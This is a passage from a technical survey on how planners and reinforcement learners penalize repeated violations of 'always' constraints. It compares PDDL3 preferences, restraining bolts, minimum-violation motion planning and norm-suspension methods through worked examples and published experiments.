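The counts and totals include the forced first action. Without action costs, the planner only happened to choose the plan with more breaches. Action costs make that plan better by 5, so an optimal planner must choose it over the one that restores v. As with the hospital robot, a larger weight would not change the difference.

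The same reasoning can also lead a planner to comply. If restoring v took fewer actions than leaving it low, the planner would restore it for that reason alone. The preference would not affect the choice, and a change in fuel prices or road conditions could reverse it.

A planner's indifference to further breaches is the easier problem to fix, because any added penalty for each breach, however small, would make it choose the plan with fewer breaches. Where further breaches save time or fuel, the added penalty has to outweigh the saving.

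### What the published evaluations count

No published evaluation of these planners appears to count repeated violations of a single always preference. The conclusions above are therefore based on the definitions, algorithms and worked examples, not on measurements of finished plans.

Ceriani and Gerevini report the percentage of always preferences that each plan satisfies. They tested the indifferent case, giving every always preference a value of one and every action a cost of zero. Some of their tests involve rovers that should always avoid certain locations, like the hospital robot and its ward. In the largest rover problem, the planner LAMA, running on the compiled version, satisfied 90 per cent of ten always preferences, so it broke one. If the broken preference was about a forbidden location, the percentage would be the same whether the rover crossed that location once or stayed there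 all day.

Violations were far more common in the truck problems. The largest had 99 always preferences. LAMA satisfied 77 per cent of them, LPRPG-P 51 per cent and a planner called Mercury 39 per cent, so they broke roughly 23, 49 and 60 respectively. With so many broken in one plan, the planner's behaviour after a first breach could affect much of the plan's quality, but the results do not report that behaviour.

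Percassi and Gerevini use two measures. The competition's quality score divides the cost of the best known plan by the cost of the plan under test, and the second measure divides the total weight of the violated preferences by the total weight of all preferences. Both depend only on which preferences fail. The results do show that compilation works well for avoiding first breaches. When only "always" preferences counted, the best planner on compiled problems scored about 89 over 100 problems, and LPRPG-P scored about 53 on the original problems.

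Coles and Coles tested LPRPG-P on a problem about a power substation. The substation's voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05, and should preferably stay between 0.97 and 1.03. Operators would presumably care how long the voltage stayed outside the narrower band. But if the user expresses that band as a single "always" preference, a plan that leaves it for one period gets the same score as a plan that leaves it for the whole day.

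The missing figures would be easy to produce. A program could replay each finished plan and count the states in which the condition is false. Comparing plans that violate the same preferences would then show how often planners commit avoidable violations because further ones add no penalty.

### Counting each object separately

PDDL3 offers a partial remedy through the position of the quantifier "forall". Gerevini and Long illustrate it with a group of tourists. In this version, the quantifier is inside the preference:

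```
(preference VisitParis
  (forall (?x - tourist)
    (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

This is one preference about the whole group. If at least one tourist fails to visit Paris, the violation count is 1, and it stays at 1 if nobody goes. The other version puts the quantifier outside:

```
(forall (?x - tourist)
  (preference VisitParis
    (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

Now each tourist has a separate preference with the same name, and the count is the number of tourists who fail to visit Paris.

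The same change works for an always preference. Gerevini and Long give the condition that the energy of every rover should always stay above 5 units, with "forall" inside "always". Written as a single preference, it covers the whole fleet, so once one rover runs low the others can run low for free. Putting "forall" outside the preference gives each rover its own charge. With three rovers and a weight of 10, the penalties are:

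| What happens | Quantifier inside | Quantifier outside |
|---|---|---|
| One rover runs low once | 10 | 10 |
| The same rover runs low five times | 10 | 10 |
| Two rovers run low once each | 10 | 20 |
| All three run low once each | 10 | 30 |
| All three stay low for the rest of the run | 10 | 30 |

The meaning of an "always" constraint depends on whether "forall" stands inside or outside "preference". Its position relative to "always" makes no difference, because "at every moment, every rover has enough energy" and "every rover has enough energy at every moment" are the same condition.

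With N objects and weight w, the penalty is w times the number of objects with at least one breach, so it never exceeds Nw. Counting each object separately therefore replaces one saturating penalty with N smaller ones, each of which still reaches its maximum after one breach.

A one-off penalty can lead a planner to concentrate the damage in one place. Suppose the hospital robot can take a shortcut through either of two wards, with a separate one-off charge of 20 for each. Crossing ward A saves 5 minutes and crossing ward B saves 6. If the robot has already had to cross ward A once, crossing it on the five remaining trips saves 25 minutes at no further charge. Crossing ward B on those trips saves 30 minutes but adds 20 to the penalty. The robot therefore crosses ward A every time, and the penalty protects only the patients in ward B.

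When a preference is quantified over more than one object, the penalty can grow with the severity of a breach. In the competition's shopping problem, the preference against two trucks at the same market applies to every market and every ordered pair of trucks. If it is read literally, two trucks at one market violate two preferences, one for each order of the pair, and three trucks violate six. Each violation has a weight of 2, so the penalty is 4 for two trucks and 12 for three, and the third truck adds more than the second did. But each ordered pair still counts only once at each market.

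Users can also quantify over objects that represent occasions. If the six deliveries in the hospital problem are objects, "forall" can give each delivery its own preference against entering the ward. A robot forced to cross the ward on the first delivery then still has a reason to take the detour on the others. This is close to a penalty for each breach, and using time slots as the objects would amount to penalizing by time. However, the user must list every occasion in advance, the model must track which delivery is under way, and a robot that has entered the ward can still go in and out without further penalty until that delivery ends.

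More preferences also make the planning problem larger. Instead of building a separate monitor for every object, HPLAN-P uses one "parameterized" monitor and tracks its position for each object. Ceriani and Gerevini's compiler turns an action that could break m preferences, depending on the state, into 2m actions. An action that could break 20 preferences becomes 40 actions, while the more obvious translation they rejected could produce 2²⁰, or more than a million.

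### Costly variables

In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) build the same idea into a language for rules called violation enumeration language, which extends linear temporal logic with variables that stand for objects. A rule's writer can mark a variable as "costly" by putting it in angle brackets. The violation cost is the number of objects for which the rule fails, or the number of combinations of objects if there are several costly variables.

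Their example is a robot that shops for a person who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them. It has two rules:

⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The first rule forbids the robot from leaving the shop with objects it has not bought, and penalizes it for each one. Under the second, in which F means "eventually", the robot should leave with as many objects as possible. Each rule has a weight and a priority. The robot can trade off rules of equal priority, but no gain on a lower-priority rule can justify a worse result on a higher one. The rule against shoplifting has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

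Kasenberg and colleagues model the robot's world as a Markov decision process made up of objects. The robot can compute its policy with value iteration, a standard method for such problems. Value iteration can handle chance, but they assume that the result of every action is certain, so they do not test how the rule works when accidents can cause a breach.

The costly variable can prevent further violations when one is unavoidable. Suppose the shop is closing and the robot has to leave with no money and the glasses jammed in its gripper. It will break the shoplifting rule whatever it does, but it can still choose whether to take the watch. If the rule used an ordinary "for every object" quantifier, its cost would be 1 with or without the watch. The lower-priority rule would then determine the choice, and the robot would steal the watch too. With the costly variable, taking the watch raises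 the shoplifting cost from 1 to 2, so the robot leaves it on the shelf.

The priority system makes a saturated rule particularly weak. No number of extra objects can justify the first theft, but under the ordinary quantifier, even the smallest gain on a lower-priority rule can justify later ones.

The costly variable still charges only once for each object. If the robot carried the unpaid glasses back into the shop and out again, it would break the rule for the same object and the cost would stay at 1. This hardly matters in a shop, because taking the same glasses out twice does little more harm than taking them once, but it would matter much more for a rule about entering a ward.

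The robot's explanations also leave out the difference between the two kinds of quantifier. When a person asks what rules it follows, the program treats costly variables as ordinary "for every" statements, because Kasenberg and colleagues wanted to keep the sentences simple. The robot answers that it must not leave the store while holding anything it has not bought. A listener cannot tell from this answer whether a second stolen object would count against the robot.

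## What reinforcement learners do after a first breach

A planner is given its constraints in the problem description, but a reinforcement learner observes only states and rewards. A designer who wants it to keep an "always" constraint therefore has to build the constraint into those states and rewards.

### Restraining bolts

One way to do this is the *restraining bolt*, which De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. A bolt is a list of pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ), in which φᵢ is a temporal logic formula and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. Each formula has its own monitor. The learner acts in an extended Markov decision process, whose states have the form

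(q₁, …, qₘ, s)

where s is the state of the world as the learner observes it and qᵢ is the current state of monitor i. At each step the learner receives its ordinary task reward, plus rᵢ for every formula that the run so far satisfies.

In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a robot serving at a party should give each person exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot observes where the items and the people are, but not anyone's age or what they have already received. Only the bolt uses that information. The robot can still learn to follow the rules because it also sees the monitors' states, which track the run's progress toward satisfying each formula. Without these states, it could not act differently at different stages.

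The paper's stated aim is for the agent to conform "as much as possible" to the specifications, but the reward for an always constraint supports this aim only until the first breach. Suppose the designer writes the ban on serving alcohol to minors as a separate formula. The robot earns a reward of r at every step until it serves alcohol to a minor. The monitor then enters its absorbing violation state, Vio, and the robot loses this reward for the rest of the run. Serving alcohol to a minor again doesn't reduce its reward any further.

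The designer can instead make the bolt give its reward only once, by adding a marker called Done that becomes true at the end of the run. The robot then receives r if it never served a minor and nothing if it did. The first violation therefore loses the robot r, and later ones lose it nothing more, as with a one-time penalty.

### The learned values before and after a breach

Most of the experiments below use Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. When the action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the learner moves its estimate towards

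r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. After training, it chooses the action with the highest estimate.

In the extended process, the learner has separate estimates for the same world state before and after a breach. The monitor never leaves Vio, so the estimates for Vio depend only on one another. If the monitor adds no reward or penalty there, these estimates satisfy the same equation as in a task with no constraint. The learner therefore acquires one policy to follow before a breach and another to follow afterwards, and the second is the policy it would have learned without the constraint.

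Adding a fixed reward of c at every step in Vio doesn't help either, because with n steps left it adds the same amount, c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), to every estimate, as long as no action changes n.

The hospital robot's last trip is an example of this. Suppose the robot receives −1 for each minute of travel. Before any penalty, crossing the ward gives a total reward of −3 and the detour gives −8. Without discounting, the robot learns the following values.

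| Charge | Cross, no earlier breach | Detour, no earlier breach | Cross, after a breach | Detour, after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 once | −23 | −8 | −3 | −8 |
| 20 for every trip from the first crossing on | −23 | −8 | −23 | −28 |
| 20 for each crossing | −23 | −8 | −23 | −8 |

Before any breach, the detour is better by 15 under all three rules. After a breach, it stays better by 15 only under the rule that penalizes every crossing. Under the other two, crossing is better by 5, the number of minutes it saves.

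Training approaches these values, but a real learner may not reach them. A learner that seldom breaches the constraint gets little practice in Vio, so it may behave haphazardly there. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so it might also carry caution learned before a breach over to the states after it. Careless behaviour after a breach could therefore come from the penalty or from too little training, and an experiment would have to separate the two.

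### The merchant and the two dangerous areas

The experiment closest to this problem is in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), which modifies the restraining bolt so that its monitors detect violations instead of compliance. The learner receives −r when a monitor detects a violation, and the monitor then resets so that it can detect the next one.

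The test environment is a grid map on which a merchant travels from home to a market on the far side. On the way it can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks. It earns rewards for gathering these resources and for unloading them at the market, and loses reward for unloading them anywhere else. Bandits attack in dangerous areas of the map, where the merchant can fight, give up its inventory by unloading it, or try to run away, which always fails in these experiments. With no rules in force, the trained merchant took the route with the most resources and fought its way through the dangerous areas.

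Neufeld and colleagues then added two rules, which they call "pacifist":

- Do not enter a dangerous area. Penalty: 5.
- If bandits attack in a dangerous area, unload the inventory. Penalty for failing to do so: 120.

The unloading rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only after the merchant has broken the rule against entering dangerous areas. The merchant trained for 5,000 episodes, each a single attempt at the journey. The experimenters set the environment to keep it moving towards the market, which forced it through one dangerous area. It could avoid a second one later, but the route through that area offered more resources.

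The trained merchant had to enter the first area, where it unloaded its goods, but it could avoid the second and went around it. A one-off charge fails when a forced breach is followed by a free choice like this. Here, because of the reset, entering the second area would also have incurred the penalty of 5.

Neufeld and colleagues write that without the reset the merchant would not have avoided the second area, "as it would be punished either way after the first violation". They argue this from the monitor's structure and do not report training an agent without the reset.

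The argument holds for the rule against entering. In their scheme the learner incurs the penalty at every step at which the monitor is in its final state, and the monitor stays there unless someone resets it. The merchant would therefore incur a penalty of 5 at each step from the first area to the market, whichever route it took. But two other things could still affect its choice. If the routes differ in length, the longer one adds a penalty of 5 for each extra step, which could favour either route. The unloading rule would also still apply in full, because the merchant obeyed it in the first area. In the second area it would have to give up whatever it had collected since the first, or fight and incur the penalty of 120. This might have kept it out even though the rule against entering no longer deterred it.

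In a 2025 follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan computed the penalties instead of choosing them by trial and error. They used multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which treats each rule as a separate objective, to find the smallest weights that produce the required behaviour. These were 2.9 for the rule against entering and 67.7 for the unloading rule, in place of 5 and 120, and the merchant behaved as before. If a weight of 67.7 on the unloading rule had been enough by itself, the rule against entering would have needed almost no weight. It needed 2.9, so it does influence the merchant at that setting. At the original 120, the unloading rule might have been enough by itself. Neufeld and colleagues have published their code, and one more training run without the reset would probably show whether it was.

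The 2025 paper also proves that if a policy is the best possible for every rule at once, it minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each rule. The proof depends on the reset, which the paper builds into the definition of the extended process. With an absorbing monitor, the same sum would count the steps since the first violation, regardless of what the agent did in them.

### Counting later breaches in Pac-Man

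A later experiment provides counts, where the merchant experiment reports a path on a map. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks to play a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze with two ghosts. There are also two "power pellets", and eating either one lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while. Each ghost eaten earns 200 points, and Pac-Man can eat up to four in a game.

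One pair of rules makes a breach unavoidable. The "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts, but the "hungry" rule, which usually takes priority, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The best Pac-Man can do is eat one ghost and then stop, even though each further ghost is worth as much as 20 food pellets.

The experimenters trained 20 policies with each of two learning methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-networks (DQN), and ran each policy for 10,000 games. The averages per game were:

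| Policy | Ghosts eaten | Failures to eat one in time | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no rules | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% |
| PPO, both rules | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% |
| DQN, no rules | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% |
| DQN, both rules | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% |

The PPO player nearly always broke the vegan rule once, as the higher-priority rule required, but it ate more than one ghost in only 5.6 per cent of games. The DQN player ate fewer ghosts, but this is weak evidence of restraint after a first breach, because the player mostly played badly and broke the higher-priority rule in about four games out of ten.

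The monitors again reset after each violation, and there is no comparison run without the reset, so the player with no rules is a rough substitute. With a one-off penalty, a player that eats its first ghost in time has satisfied the hungry rule and can't be penalized again under the vegan rule. The rest of the game is then the same for it as for a player with no rules. If it learned that part equally well, its total should end up much closer to 3.6 than to 1. The measured 1.03 is therefore good evidence that penalizing each breach works after a forced one, though how badly a one-off penalty would have done is still an inference.

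### Holding the reward at a fixed value

Adalat and Belardinelli made the opposite choice. After a safety violation, their reward monitors give a fixed value ζ, which is zero or negative, for the rest of the run. This value also replaces the rewards for all the other specifications, including those for completing the task.

They give two reasons for keeping rewards low after a violation. First, some safety failures, such as a self-driving car running a red light, do not end the run immediately, and they argue that the agent should not be able to recover to a positive return afterwards. A one-off penalty of 20 allows such a recovery, since a robot can make up the 20 with more deliveries. Second, low rewards help with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which past action caused a reward or penalty. As the learner updates its estimates, it assigns a lower value to the act that led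 to the low rewards.

The ban on recovery covers only what the agent earns from the violation onwards, so the agent keeps whatever it earned earlier. Suppose a monitor gives a reward of 5 at each of 100 steps and ζ is zero. An agent that violates the rule at step 20 loses the rewards for steps 20 to 100, a total of 405, while one that violates it at step 100 loses 5. The deterrent is strong at the start of a run and almost gone by the end, and an agent that violates the rule late can still finish with a large positive total.

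The credit assignment argument explains how a stream of penalties can teach the learner to avoid a first violation, but it doesn't show that the stream teaches this better than a single penalty at the moment of the violation. With a per-step penalty of ζ = −1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an endless stream is worth −10 at the unsafe step. A single penalty of 10 at that step has the same value, and the learner receives it immediately instead of having to pass later penalties back through many updates.

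When the run continues after a violation, the design removes the incentive to do the task as well as the incentive to avoid further breaches of the same rule. The hospital robot would no longer earn anything for its deliveries. Crossing the ward, taking the detour and standing in a corridor would all be worth the same, provided that they left the same number of steps. If the robot also had a safety rule against blocking fire exits, it would have no incentive to follow that rule either, because ζ has replaced every other reward and penalty. A separate one-off penalty for each rule would at least preserve the penalty for the first blocked exit.

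This indifference has one advantage over a one-off penalty, which leaves the task rewards in place, so further breaches can increase the robot's total reward. When ζ replaces those rewards, the robot gains nothing from further breaches unless they change the length of the run. The design suits failures after which nothing the agent does has any value, so it is a poor fit for a delivery robot, because people still want their deliveries after it has strayed into a ward.

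Adalat and Belardinelli tested their monitors in 12 standard environments, including balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and crossing a frozen lake. They compared the environments' usual reward functions with Boolean monitors (which treat a condition as true or false) and quantitative monitors (which grade how far it holds). Their main measure was task completion, a score between 0 and 1 that they calculated at the last step and hid from the learner. The quantitative monitors scored higher than the Boolean ones in 11 of the 12 environments. In Acrobot, where the learner has to swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height, the quantitative monitors averaged 95 per cent and the Boolean ones 5 per cent. The usual reward function beat both kinds of monitor in most of the environments.

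These results cover how fast and how well the agents learn their tasks, but do not count breaches after the first. Later breaches could hardly occur in the pole-balancing task, because the safety rule is "always balanced" and the run ends when the pole tips too far.

### Penalties that make it worthwhile to end the run

When the hospital robot paid for every minute after its first crossing, it gained even more from crossing again, because that shortened the run. In general, if an agent pays a penalty of size p at every step after a breach, then cutting the rest of the run from N steps to n saves it

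p(N − n)

before discounting. With ζ = 0 there is nothing to save, but Adalat and Belardinelli also allow negative values.

They use the same effect in Acrobot, where they add a constant −1 per step, unrelated to any violation, so that the learner looks for a faster solution. A steady penalty gives the learner a reason to finish quickly, which helps when finishing means completing the task.

After a safety violation, the quickest way to end an episode may be unsafe. Suppose a self-driving car has run a red light and now receives only ζ = −1 at each step until it reaches its destination or crashes. It can improve its total only by ending the episode sooner. Speeding would shorten the episode, and crashing immediately would shorten it further.

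Pac-Man would have a similar incentive if its monitors did not reset. In the version with only the vegan rule, the experimenters searched for a good penalty and settled on 1,637 points. Without the reset, Pac-Man would lose that many points at every step after eating its first ghost. Over thirty more steps, it would lose 49,110 points before discounting, whereas being caught by a ghost would end the game with a loss of 500. A player that had eaten one ghost by accident would do best to get caught by another as soon as possible. The reset prevents this by limiting the penalty to the steps where Pac-Man eats a ghost.

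### Rewards for compliance that make it worthwhile to delay

The original restraining bolt has the opposite effect. It gives a reward at every step where the run so far satisfies the formula, so a longer run can collect more. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles that kept producing rewards, a tendency that *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* calls "procrastination".

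In a small example, a merchant starts in a dangerous area among bandits. It can reach a rock after two steps, a tree after four and the market after ten. It earns 50 for extracting each resource and 100 for unloading it at the market. The rule is never to take wood, and the merchant earns r for every step at which it complies, including steps spent among the bandits, where there is no tree. If it keeps trying to escape, it fails every time, and the run ends after 15 attempts with a penalty of 50.

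The paper compares three policies. Their values are:

- Take only the ore: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)
- Take the ore and the wood: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴
- Stay among the bandits: r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

The designer wants the merchant to take only the ore. For this to beat taking the wood as well, the lost payment rγ⁴ has to exceed the gain from the wood, 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

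r > 50 + 100γ⁶

which is 103.14 when γ = 0.9. For it to beat staying among the bandits, the ore has to be worth more than five extra steps of payments:

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

With γ = 0.9 this requires r to be below 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions. At r = 80, for example, taking only the ore is worth about 596, taking the wood too is worth 612, and staying among the bandits is worth 625.

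In this calculation, a merchant that takes the wood loses r only for that one step, as if the monitor had reset. The ordinary monitor for an always constraint would stop paying for the rest of the run. The merchant would then lose six payments instead of one, and the lower limit on r would fall from 103.14 to

(50 + 100γ⁶) / (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) ≈ 22.01.

Any value of r between 22.01 and 59.99 would now seem to work. But the merchant has another option, which the paper does not consider. It can fail to escape a few times, collecting r at each attempt, and then fight its way out, take the ore and go to market. Let V be the value of taking only the ore without delay. Waiting k steps first is worth r(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏV, which exceeds V whenever

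r > (1 − γ)V.

V itself includes some of the payments r. Putting in its value with γ = 0.9 gives an upper limit on r of about 21.62, whatever the length of the delay. r would have to be below this limit to prevent dawdling and above 22.01 to protect the tree, so no value does both, although the gap is now much smaller.

The margin is small enough that changing the discount factor, γ, can remove it. With γ = 0.85 and an absorbing monitor, any r between about 21.1 and 42.5 would work. Neufeld and colleagues point out, however, that the designer may already have tuned γ to help the agent learn its main task and may not be free to change it.

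An absorbing monitor can deter the first theft with smaller rewards here, because a single breach forfeits every later reward. After that theft, the agent has no more of these rewards to lose, so the monitor does not protect a second tree.

An agent that is penalized for violations instead of rewarded for compliance gets no reward for waiting, but it may still have a reason not to finish. In the 2025 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues also trained the merchant without the setting that pushes it towards the market. Every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area. With only the rule against entering such areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, committing no violations and selling nothing.

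They then added a higher-priority rule that the merchant must reach the market before sunset. The computed weights were 15.5 for the sunset rule and 57.5 for the rule against dangerous areas. The sunset rule could take priority despite its smaller weight, presumably because trading income also favoured the journey. The two rules now conflicted, so a breach was unavoidable even though the environment no longer forced the merchant to move. The merchant went through the first dangerous area, avoided the second, where the route offered more resources, and reached the market before sunset.

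## Charging for every step or every episode of violation

Singapore's official driving handbooks advise drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and forbid crossing a double white line. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, point out that a self-driving car may have to break one of these rules if it meets a badly parked vehicle beside such a line. It has to if the lane is too narrow for two cars and the gap. If the car crosses the line, other road users need it to return to its own side soon, but a one-off penalty gives it no reason to.

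The obstacle to charging repeatedly is the monitor's absorbing violation state. Researchers have kept the monitor out of it by deleting the offending states from the run before judging it, by suspending the rule while the agent breaks it, or by returning the monitor to an earlier state after each violation.

### Deleting the states that break the rule

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, planned routes for a car that cannot reach its destination without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a stalled vehicle blocks its lane. They score each route by its *level of unsafety*. To find it, delete some states from the run and check whether the remaining states satisfy the rule. Each deletion costs the rule's weight, and the level of unsafety is the cost of the cheapest set of deletions that works.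 For a run w and a rule with weight ϖ,

λ(w) = min { ϖ × |I| : w without the states in I satisfies the rule }

where I is a set of positions in the run and |I| is its size. Such a set always exists, because Reyes Castro and colleagues stipulate that an empty run satisfies every rule.

If the rule "always clean" has weight 10 and a truck passes through six states (clean, dirty, dirty, clean, dirty, clean), the level of unsafety λ is 30, because all three dirty states must be removed for the remaining states to satisfy the rule. A fourth dirty state would raise λ to 40. For any "always" constraint, λ is the weight times the number of states that violate it.

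Taking the minimum matters when more than one set of deletions would make a run satisfy a rule. Suppose the truck may visit a depot at most once, again with weight 10. It spends two states at the depot, three states away and one more state at the depot. The penalty is 10 for deleting the second visit, 20 for deleting the first, and 30 for deleting the three states in between, which joins the two visits into one. The level of unsafety is the smallest of these penalties, 10.

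This scoring changes which plan is optimal in the planning example where v had to fall below 5 once. With a weight of 10 and action costs included, letting v sink to 1 now scores 44 and restoring it scores 29, so an optimal planner restores v.

For a moving car, Reyes Castro and colleagues multiply the weight by the time spent in each deleted state. Three seconds in the oncoming lane then incur three times the penalty of one second, regardless of how many states the model uses to represent that time.

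The planner uses a monitor with extra arrows instead of trying deletions one by one. On an extra arrow, the monitor reads a state without changing position, which adds a weight of ϖ. Ordinary arrows have zero weight. When the truck gets dirty, the ordinary arrow leads to Vio, while the extra arrow leads back to the satisfied position and adds ϖ. The lowest total weight of any accepted path through the monitor equals the level of unsafety.

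This result holds only if the extra arrows are loops, each leading from a position back to itself, as the idea of deleting a state implies. As printed, the 2013 definition adds arrows between every pair of positions, which would include one from Vio back to the satisfied position. A run could then enter Vio without charge at its first breach, stay there through any number of others, and be charged only once, when it leaves.

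### Routes for a car that has to break a rule

Reyes Castro and colleagues sort their traffic rules into priority classes. They add up the levels of unsafety within each class and compare routes class by class, starting with the most important. Travel time only breaks ties, so no saving in time can justify even a brief breach. The hospital robot, by contrast, could trade minutes against penalties.

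The planner, MVRRT*, grows a tree of possible movements from the car's starting position. It repeatedly picks a random position, connects it to nearby positions from which the car can physically reach it, and reroutes existing branches through it wherever that lowers their cost. Each position also has a monitor state. The paper sketches a proof that the best route in the tree converges to the best possible route as the planner samples more positions.

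The simulated car had to stay off the pavement (first class) and not cross solid centre lines (second class). In the third class, driving in the wrong direction had a weight of 1 per unit of time, and crossing dotted centre lines had a weight of 10 per crossing. Both line rules charge for each crossing, however long it takes.

In one test, two obstacles blocked the car's lane. With only the pavement and direction rules in force, the car returned to its own lane between the obstacles, and its level of unsafety was 46.4. When the researchers added the dotted-line rule, the car stayed in the oncoming lane until it had passed both obstacles. This route scored 84.1, compared with 87.4 for the earlier route under the same rules. These figures fit a route with two line crossings instead of four, which saves 20 in crossing charges and adds about 17 for driving on the wrong side. The charge for each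 crossing therefore made the car break the direction rule for longer. Reyes Castro and colleagues wanted this effect because they did not want the car to keep changing lanes, but a designer who cared mainly about time in the oncoming lane would not.

In another test, the planner removed a second breach of the same rule. An early solution crossed the solid line twice and scored (0, 2, 48.1) for the three classes. With more computing time, the planner found a route that crossed it once and scored (0, 1, 25.17). A one-off charge would have given both routes the same score in the second class. The second-class scores are more reliable than the third-class ones, because a caption lists three dotted-line crossings on the later route, which at 10 each would exceed 25.17.

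The planner will also choose a much slower route to shorten a violation. In a test without the solid-line rule, its route after 60 seconds of computation had a third-class score of 28.3. After 120 seconds, it had switched to a much slower route, which lasted 215.8 units of time and scored 1.6.

The researchers also ran the planner on a self-driving golf cart at the National University of Singapore, at about 10 kilometres an hour. The cart moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car, then returned to its own lane, even though cutting through the oncoming lane on the curve would have been quicker. Under a one-off charge with travel time as the tie-breaker, that shortcut would have scored better. The researchers did not test such a charge, so this is an inference from the scoring rule.

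### Keeping or suspending a norm

MVRRT* assumes that the car knows the result of each movement. Kasenberg and Scheutz apply a similar idea to Markov decision processes, in which an accident can cause a breach. At each step their agent chooses an ordinary action and, for each norm, one of two *norm actions*: keep or suspend. If the monitor is in position q and the agent observes σ, the next position is

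δ(q, σ) if the agent keeps the norm

q if the agent suspends it

where δ is the monitor's ordinary transition rule. Suspending a norm freezes its monitor for one step and costs the norm's weight w. The violation cost of a run is

Viol = Σ γᵗ wₜ

where wₜ is w if the agent suspends the norm at step t and 0 if it keeps it. With several norms, the agent adds up their costs.

For an always constraint, the agent has to suspend the norm at every step in breach, because leaving it in force at even one of those steps would send the monitor to Vio. Before discounting, the total penalty therefore equals the level of unsafety.

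An agent cannot always know in advance which steps will need a suspension. Suppose the hospital robot keeps its ward rule as it sets off on the detour and then strays into the ward by accident. If the choice to keep the rule were final, the monitor would now be in Vio. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the agent revise all its past norm actions after every step. It lists the monitor positions that some sequence of keeps and suspensions could have produced, given what has actually happened, together with the lowest cost C of reaching each one. It ignores positions from which it could no longer satisfy the norms. Among the others, it picks the position with the lowest value of

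C + γᵗ⁺¹ Viol*

where Viol* is the lowest expected cost from that position onwards. The hospital robot therefore relabels the accidental step as a suspension, accepts the charge, and has its monitor back in the satisfied position. If it stays in the ward for another step, it incurs another charge.

Relabelling cannot reduce the penalty for breaching an always constraint, since each bad step needs its own suspension, but it can change how the agent interprets other rules. For example, if a truck is allowed one visit to the depot but returns for a second, the agent at first treats the second visit as suspended. Once the second visit lasts longer than the first, treating the first as suspended and the second as permitted gives a lower penalty.

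### The vacuum robot's choices

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on their simulated vacuum cleaner, with γ = 0.99. The robot works in two rooms. A person moves between them with probability 0.125 at each step and, in most of the tests, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. There are four norms:

- All rooms must always be clean. Weight: 1.
- The robot must not suffer damage. Weight: 200.
- People must not come to harm. Weight: 40,000.
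- The robot must not talk to people while they are speaking. Weight: 5.

The first test used only the cleaning norm. The robot vacuumed for as long as it could, stopped to recharge, and carried on. Stopping incurs a penalty of 1 for each step at which the rooms are dirty, but a flat battery would mean suspending the norm forever, for a total penalty of up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. This test also gives the most direct evidence about behaviour after a breach, because the first mess breaks "always clean" and a one-off penalty would have given the robot no reason to clean afterwards.

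The other three tests set norms against each other.

| Situation | Choice | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | Wait | 2.97 | Vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Vacuum it | 200 | Leave it for one step | At least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, with the person on the phone | Interrupt with a warning, then leave the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

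Waiting for the puddle suspends the cleaning norm for three steps, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. If the person made a mess in the other room meanwhile, the robot went to vacuum it. The second mess added no penalty during those steps because the puddle had already broken the norm, but cleaning it early shortened the total time the rooms were dirty.

Leaving the glass for one step adds a penalty of 1 for the dirty room and 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,000 for the risk that the person walks in, so the robot damages itself to remove the glass. In the last test, the robot can warn the person. It needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds another 100.

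These tests are small. Kasenberg and Scheutz report that the time and memory the method requires grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm doubles the number of combinations of norm actions, so four norms give 16 combinations for every ordinary action.

### Discounting makes late breaches cheap

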